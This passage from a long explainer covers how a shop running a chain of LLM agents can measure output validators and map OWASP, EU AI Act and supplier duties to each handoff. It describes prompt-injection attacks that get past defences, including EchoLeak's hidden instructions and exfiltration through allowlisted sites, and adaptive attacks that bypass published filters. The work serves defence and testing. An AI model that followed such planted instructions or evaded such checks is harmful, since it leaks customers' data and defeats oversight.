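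The shop can measure how much an extra validator helps by running it on the unsafe outputs that the current validator missed. If the current validator misses 20% of unsafe outputs and the new one catches a quarter of those misses, the combined miss rate is 15%, however well the new validator performs on everything else. An extra validator is more likely to help if it has access to different information. Two guards that read the same reply can both miss "the blue option", but a rule that compares the customer's login with the rows C read doesn't depend on the reply's wording.

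### What a perfect score on seven examples proves

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 to check the text of an agent's responses. Llama Guard 3 flagged all 4 dangerous outputs and none of the 3 harmless ones, which the paper reports as a 100% detection rate and a 0% false positive rate.

A confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. If a validator's true recall is r, it catches all four outputs with probability r⁴. For a recall of 39.8%, that probability is 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. The interval for recall therefore runs from about 40% to 100%. By the same method, the interval for the false positive rate runs from 0% to about 71%.

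A perfect score on more examples would be much stronger evidence. A validator would have to catch 36 of 36 unsafe outputs to raise the lower end of the interval to 90%, and 368 of 368 to raise it to 99%.

Even these intervals are valid only if the examples are a random sample of what the validator will receive. All four dangerous outputs came from one model, and three of them involved shell commands or stolen files. In further tests, Llama Guard 3 classified the markup around a harmless tool call as violent crime. Testing on three ordinary sentences could not have revealed that error, but any service that passes tool calls between models might encounter it every day.

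Results depend on the type of test as well as its size. In one of Sidik and Rokach's 20-task tests, none of the 8 hostile tasks succeeded against their complete system, AgentWarden. But on 949 attack cases from a newer version of AgentDojo, it lowered the attack success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. They explain that AgentWarden restricts which tools an agent can call, while these attacks redirect the agent through text in the tools' results.

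Published results may also be better than typical ones. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security and warned that researchers publish successes more often than failures, which could make defences look more effective than they are. It rated the papers' real-world applicability at 2.9 out of 5 on average.

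### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the test. It is useful for comparing two versions of a validator because both are tested on the same texts. An adaptive attacker studies the validator, sees which attempts fail and changes the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that a fixed benchmark tests whether a defence recognises known injections, not whether it still protects the user's task after the attacker rewords them.

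In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most.

Repetition alone explains part of such a gap. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from the failures should do better. The shop should limit how many attempts one customer can make, and report how many attempts its testers needed as well as the share that succeeded.

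When an adaptive attack fails, the result is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an automated attacker, but the attacker received no useful feedback and could not improve, so the paper does not count the result as evidence of robustness. As a control, the shop can run the same attacker against the service with the validators off. If the attacker fails there too, the test reveals little about the validators.

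### A measurement plan for the shop

The shop should build a copy of its service with invented customers, orders and addresses. Testers can then send hostile emails without endangering anyone. If each invented customer has details that appear nowhere else, the shop can also trace where that customer's data went.

For each handoff, the shop needs recorded safe and unsafe outputs, and a way to tell which are which without relying on the validator.

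| Handoff | Unsafe output | How the test recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Repeats a hostile request from the email | The tester marked the request in advance, and a person compares it with the summary |
| Plan | Includes an action the customer may not request | A list of permitted actions, written before the test |
| Query | Reads another customer's orders | The database's record of the rows it read |
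| Rows | Contain planted text that changes what B does | A comparison of B's actions with and without the text |
| Reply | Reveals another customer's data or runs a script | A record of what the test browser displayed, ran and requested |

Recorded outputs are useful because models vary from run to run. Sidik and Rokach used a fixed collection because the same hostile prompt sometimes produced a dangerous answer and sometimes a refusal. The shop should choose its thresholds on one part of the collection and calculate recall and false positive rates on another. If a validator flags 30 of 3,000 safe outputs, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is about 0.7% to 1.4%. If it catches 360 of 400 unsafe outputs, the interval for recall is about 87% to 93%. However, 400 rewordings of one email provide far less information than 400 different attacks. The shop should also report accidental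 errors separately from attacks.

Testers should next test the complete service by sending it the same hostile emails with the validators on and off, several times each, and recording how often an attack reaches its goal. Without this comparison, the validators may get credit for the model's own refusals. Sidik and Rokach report that 92 of 100 hostile tasks were neutralised, but AgentWarden blocked only 38 of them, and the model refused the other 54. After these fixed attacks, a tester who has not worked on the validators should have a set amount of time to adapt the attacks to get past them.

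Ordinary emails should go through the same two versions. The difference in the number of completed tasks is the loss of utility. The sample should include unusual but legitimate requests, such as delivery to a new address, because these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The test oracle also needs checking. As with code scanners, a validator must not grade its own results. Using another language model as the grader introduces new errors. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader identical prompts twice, its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of pairs. The grader returned a refusal instead of a verdict for 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader labelled 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting the refusals as safe would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. On a sample weighted towards difficult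 cases, the grader identified only 69% of the attacks that a human annotator had labelled successful. The shop should judge results from database and browser records where it can, and have people label a sample of the rest.

The shop should report delay and cost alongside the security results. An average can obscure the slowest checks, so the shop should also record the time within which 95% of checks finish. In Lan and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard took about 44 milliseconds on average. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.9 seconds, and 5% of its checks took longer than 6.6 seconds. The cost per completed task should include computing, staff time for reviews, and repeated attempts.

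Escalation can make these costs much higher than a validator's own running time suggests. Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check the inputs PromptGuard was least certain about. They had to escalate 91.9% of all inputs to bring missed attacks down to 1%, and the system still blocked 40.6% of harmless inputs. One reason they had to escalate so many is that PromptGuard was often confident when it was wrong. On average, it gave the attacks it missed about a 1% probability of being attacks, so escalating only uncertain cases would have let many through. The shop's figures would differ because the test set was 88% attacks and the researchers chose strict settings for GPT-5.5, but the shop should measure its escalation rate before hiring reviewers.

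Some attacks will succeed despite validation, so the shop should measure how long it takes to notice them. Staff can place a harmless imitation of an unsafe output in the service without telling the reviewers, then record the time until someone responds. An attacker who sends 200 hostile emails a day, with one in 100 succeeding, will cause about 6 leaks if the shop notices after three days and 60 if it notices after a month. Detectors that examine finished sessions, like those in Abbasi and colleagues' study, can shorten this time, although they cannot prevent the first leak.

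A change to any component can make earlier results invalid:

- With a new model, Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe went from blocking none of the fluent attacks to blocking 49%, even though they had retrained it for that model and set its threshold by the same method.
- With new tools, detectors can change places. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the ranking of some detectors reversed once they had seen fewer than about half of the tools in use during training.
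- A new prompt can transform a model that acts as a judge. Fomin tried four prompts with the same model, and its recall for planted instructions ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt with the highest recall flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

The shop should rerun the fixed tests whenever it changes a model, prompt, tool, validator or threshold. It should compare the old and new results case by case, because the average can stay the same even if the validator catches ten attacks it used to miss and misses ten it used to stop. After changing permissions or the order of the checks, the shop should also run a new adaptive test. An outside supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the shop should run a small set of tests every day and repeat the full set if the results change.

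## What standards, laws and platform terms ask of each provider

The shop can measure how well its validators work, but that doesn't determine who has to run them. Laws, standards and suppliers' guidance assign some of this work. A law binds everyone within its scope, a standard binds a company that has promised a customer or certifier to follow it, and guidance is optional.

### OWASP's verification standard

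OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a voluntary catalogue of security requirements for systems that use AI. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. OWASP words each one so that testing, inspection or an audit can show whether a system meets it. A buyer can use individual requirements to evaluate a supplier, and could write them into the contract.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system. Level 2 applies to production systems, including those that serve customers or process personal data. Level 3 applies to targets such as critical infrastructure. The shop should therefore aim for Level 2.

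The following requirements come from OWASP's *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, a Japanese translation of a draft of the output chapter. Version 1.0 may word, number or grade them differently.

| Draft requirement | Level | Where it matters in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Check every output against a strict schema and reject any that does not match | 1 | All outputs of A, B and C |
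| Treat outputs as untrusted, for example by using parameterised queries and safe deserialisers | 1 | The query |
| Scan every answer for personal data and redact it before display | 1 | The reply |
| Get the user's explicit confirmation before high-impact actions, such as sending an email | 1 | Replacements and outgoing messages |
| Prevent outputs from triggering automatic requests to an attacker's server | 2 | Images and links in the reply |
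| Record the type of error after rejecting a badly formatted output | 2 | All outputs of A, B and C |
| Verify high-risk answers by an independent method | 3 | A refusal based on the delivery date |

Several of these requirements would have helped in the reported failures. LangChain needed to deserialise saved messages safely, and the rule on automatic requests covers the way data left Copilot in the EchoLeak attack. The draft also requires software to take an answer's citations from the retrieval records instead of letting the model write them. In EchoLeak, the hostile email contained instructions for Copilot not to cite that email.

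A product can follow the draft's suggested method and still leak data. The draft gives a list of approved sites as one way to prevent automatic requests, but the EchoLeak attack got past such a list. An auditor who only checked that the list existed would have missed the leak. To find it, they would have had to try sending data out through the approved sites.

Other requirements depend on decisions the shop has to make. A schema with a single text field accepts any reply, however hostile. The "user" who confirms an action could be the customer who wrote the hostile email, so the shop may need an employee to approve a replacement instead. Automatic redaction could remove Ana's address from a reply that asks her to confirm it.

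A contract that cites an OWASP requirement should name the version as well as the requirement. Rotating agents' credentials is numbered 9.4.4 in OWASP's *付録 D*, an inventory of controls that predates version 1.0, but C9.4.3 in version 1.0 itself. OWASP recommends citing the full form, v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbers can change again.

### Messages between models

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, has entries on insecure communication between agents and on cascading failures, in which a fault in one agent spreads to others. OWASP describes the list as a way to raise awareness and points readers to AISVS for detailed controls.

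For communication, the draft inventory calls for encrypted connections on which both agents prove their identity, and for a number or timestamp on each message so that nobody can record a valid message and send it again. These controls stop an outsider from forging or altering A's summary. They don't protect against a faithful summary of a hostile email, for the same reason that Paul and Nandy's signatures could not.

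Three other controls in the inventory are more useful to the shop:

- When one agent delegates work to another, software passes along the user's identity and permissions in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. The software around model C would then know that it was working for Ana.
- An output keeps the classification of the data behind it, so a reply based on confidential rows stays confidential.
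- Software checks a tool's output against a schema and a security policy before the output returns to an agent. This covers the rows that the database sends to B.

*OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's summary of the released standard, lists a similar control for MCP tools. Software must screen the tools' responses for prompt injection before adding them to the model's input.

The inventory's controls against cascading failures include limits on spending, tool calls and how deeply agents can delegate to one another. Circuit breakers halt the chain when it exceeds a limit, and monitoring checks for agents that block or flood each other with messages. These controls suit runaway loops, but a hostile email that goes through the shop's chain once, at the normal cost, would not trigger them.

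OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms provide hooks, which are points where other software can intervene while an agent runs, and how safety policies can use them. The aim is for the same policy to work on different platforms. The shop could write a rule that only people entitled to read a reply's sources may receive the reply, and keep that rule if it changed suppliers.

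The software that enforces this rule would need a record of those sources. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, by Pillar Security, a vendor involved in the standard, explains that a simple deployment can implement only a small mandatory core. Tracking the origin of data is optional. A platform could therefore support the standard without giving the shop the provenance labels it needs.

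Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, addresses a similar problem. Existing policy engines can decide whether to allow an action, but they don't define when an agent should consult them, what information to collect or how to enforce the decision. A contract that requires "ACS support" should specify which document is meant.

### Duties in law

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main security duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. The article leaves the provider to choose the checks at each handoff.

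Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The provider must also agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

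After amendments in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery. Ordinary customer support is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the shop adapted the same three models to rank job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need an agreement with the model supplier, and that agreement could include access to the logs of A, B and C.

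Data-protection law is more relevant to the support service in its current form. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to secure personal data appropriately, whatever software handles it. If an unrestricted query revealed other customers' orders, the company could be in breach of that duty, whether an attacker or a model's mistake caused the query. The regulation does not require a particular check on the query.

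The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It helps an organisation decide who is responsible for a risk and how to manage it. OWASP presents AISVS as a source of the testable controls that such a framework needs. The shop could use NIST's framework to make someone responsible for C's queries, and AISVS to decide what that person should test.

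### What suppliers leave to the customer

AWS advises customers who build agents to check the parameters of a tool call in several layers. It recommends a separate layer for business rules, so that a customer can change a rule without redeploying the tool. Bedrock Guardrails can test whether parameters are logically consistent, for instance whether a date range starts before it ends. Other settings limit the time and memory a tool can use and the number of calls that can run at once.

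The shop still has to supply the rules. A search for all orders between 1 and 30 September has a consistent date range, but AWS can't tell from the dates that Ana may see only her own orders. Microsoft's specification leaves a similar gap because it standardizes how to consult a policy, not what the policy should contain. Neither AWS's advice nor Microsoft's specification guarantees that a built-in filter will catch the shop's unsafe outputs. Any such guarantee would have to come from the service contract.

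The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides its guidance by role. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* covers companies responsible for things like the infrastructure that runs models and the connections between services. Despite the name, the shop probably fits better among the "application providers", which have their own guidelines. It is also an "AI customer" of the model supplier. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to check whether such a customer has mapped its cloud provider's responsibilities and put its audit requirements into contracts. A useful map for the shop would list every handoff and name one company responsible for each check.

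Some industry catalogues are stricter about outputs. FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial services, states that model output "MUST be validated" before it reaches users or other software. The check has to cover format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content. The catalogue is not law, but a bank takes on that duty if it adopts the catalogue or signs a contract based on it. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, has a requirement to encode model output, based partly on OWASP's lists of LLM risks. If the requirement is part of a company's certification, the company has to satisfy an assessor that it meets it.

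### Who checks the five handoffs

Suppose the shop buys its models from one company, rents its database from another, and adopts AISVS. The third column uses the draft requirements.

| Handoff | Who can check | What the shop must do under AISVS | Who would hold the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The shop; the model supplier can screen the text | Check A's output against a schema | The shop, and possibly the model supplier |
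| Plan | The shop | Enforce permissions that a model's output cannot override | The shop, and possibly the model supplier |
| Query | The shop; the database host can enforce the account's rights | Treat the SQL as untrusted and restrict the rows it can read | The shop and the database host |
| Rows | The shop | Check the tool's output before it returns to B | The shop, and the database host if it records results |
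| Reply | The shop; the model supplier can screen the text; the browser can enforce limits that the page sets | Redact personal data and prevent automatic requests | The shop; the browser may keep a record on the reader's device |

The shop has a duty at every handoff because AISVS applies to its whole service. The suppliers' duties depend on their contracts and any law that covers them. If the shop replaced its own lookup with a ready-made service that hid the query, it could no longer perform the third check. It would need the supplier's written commitment to restrict each query to one customer, and a way to test that the restriction works.

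The logs are also spread across companies, so the model supplier may have no record of the rows and the database host may have no record of the email. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends monitoring inputs, outputs and interactions between models. It allows another company to do some of this where that company is better placed, as long as someone communicates the monitoring requirements clearly. The shop could require each supplier to store the shop's conversation number with every record.

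The draft inventory calls for logging prompts and responses with the time, user, session and model version, along with policy and filter decisions. It also requires personal data and credentials to be removed from logs. But if the shop deleted every address, it might not be able to tell whose address appeared in Ana's reply. It could replace each address with an internal customer number, so that an investigator could see that the reply contained Cara's address without the shop storing the address again.

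### What an auditor can learn from documents

The Cloud Security Alliance calls for independent assessments at least once a year. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to collect assurance reports and to check that routine penetration tests include AI features. The assurance reports can help the shop choose a supplier, but a report on the database host would not show that the shop binds the customer's identity to every query.

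One step in HITRUST's assessment asks whether the organisation has "a written or undocumented policy". A policy establishes what the organisation expects its staff to do. For C's query, an auditor would need further evidence to find out whether they do it:

1. The written rule that every query must be limited to the current customer shows what the shop intends.
2. The code that rewrites the query shows how the shop tries to enforce the rule.
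3. Logs show whether that code ran on a sample of real queries.
4. A test with hostile emails, compared with the database's record of the rows it read, shows whether the code stopped those attacks.

A classifier's performance also needs to be measured. The draft output chapter requires a classifier to screen every response for hateful, harassing and sexually violent content, but sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. A classifier that misses most such content could therefore pass an inspection that checks only whether it runs. The shop would have to set both limits in its own contract or acceptance test.

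Beard argues that governance documents alone do not prove that controls work. His employer, LRQA, sells security services and so benefits from demand for testing, but the Gemini CLI flaw supports his argument. An auditor could have approved an operator's correctly configured list of permitted commands without learning that the program ignored the list's details. Running one forbidden command in the automatic mode would have exposed the failure.
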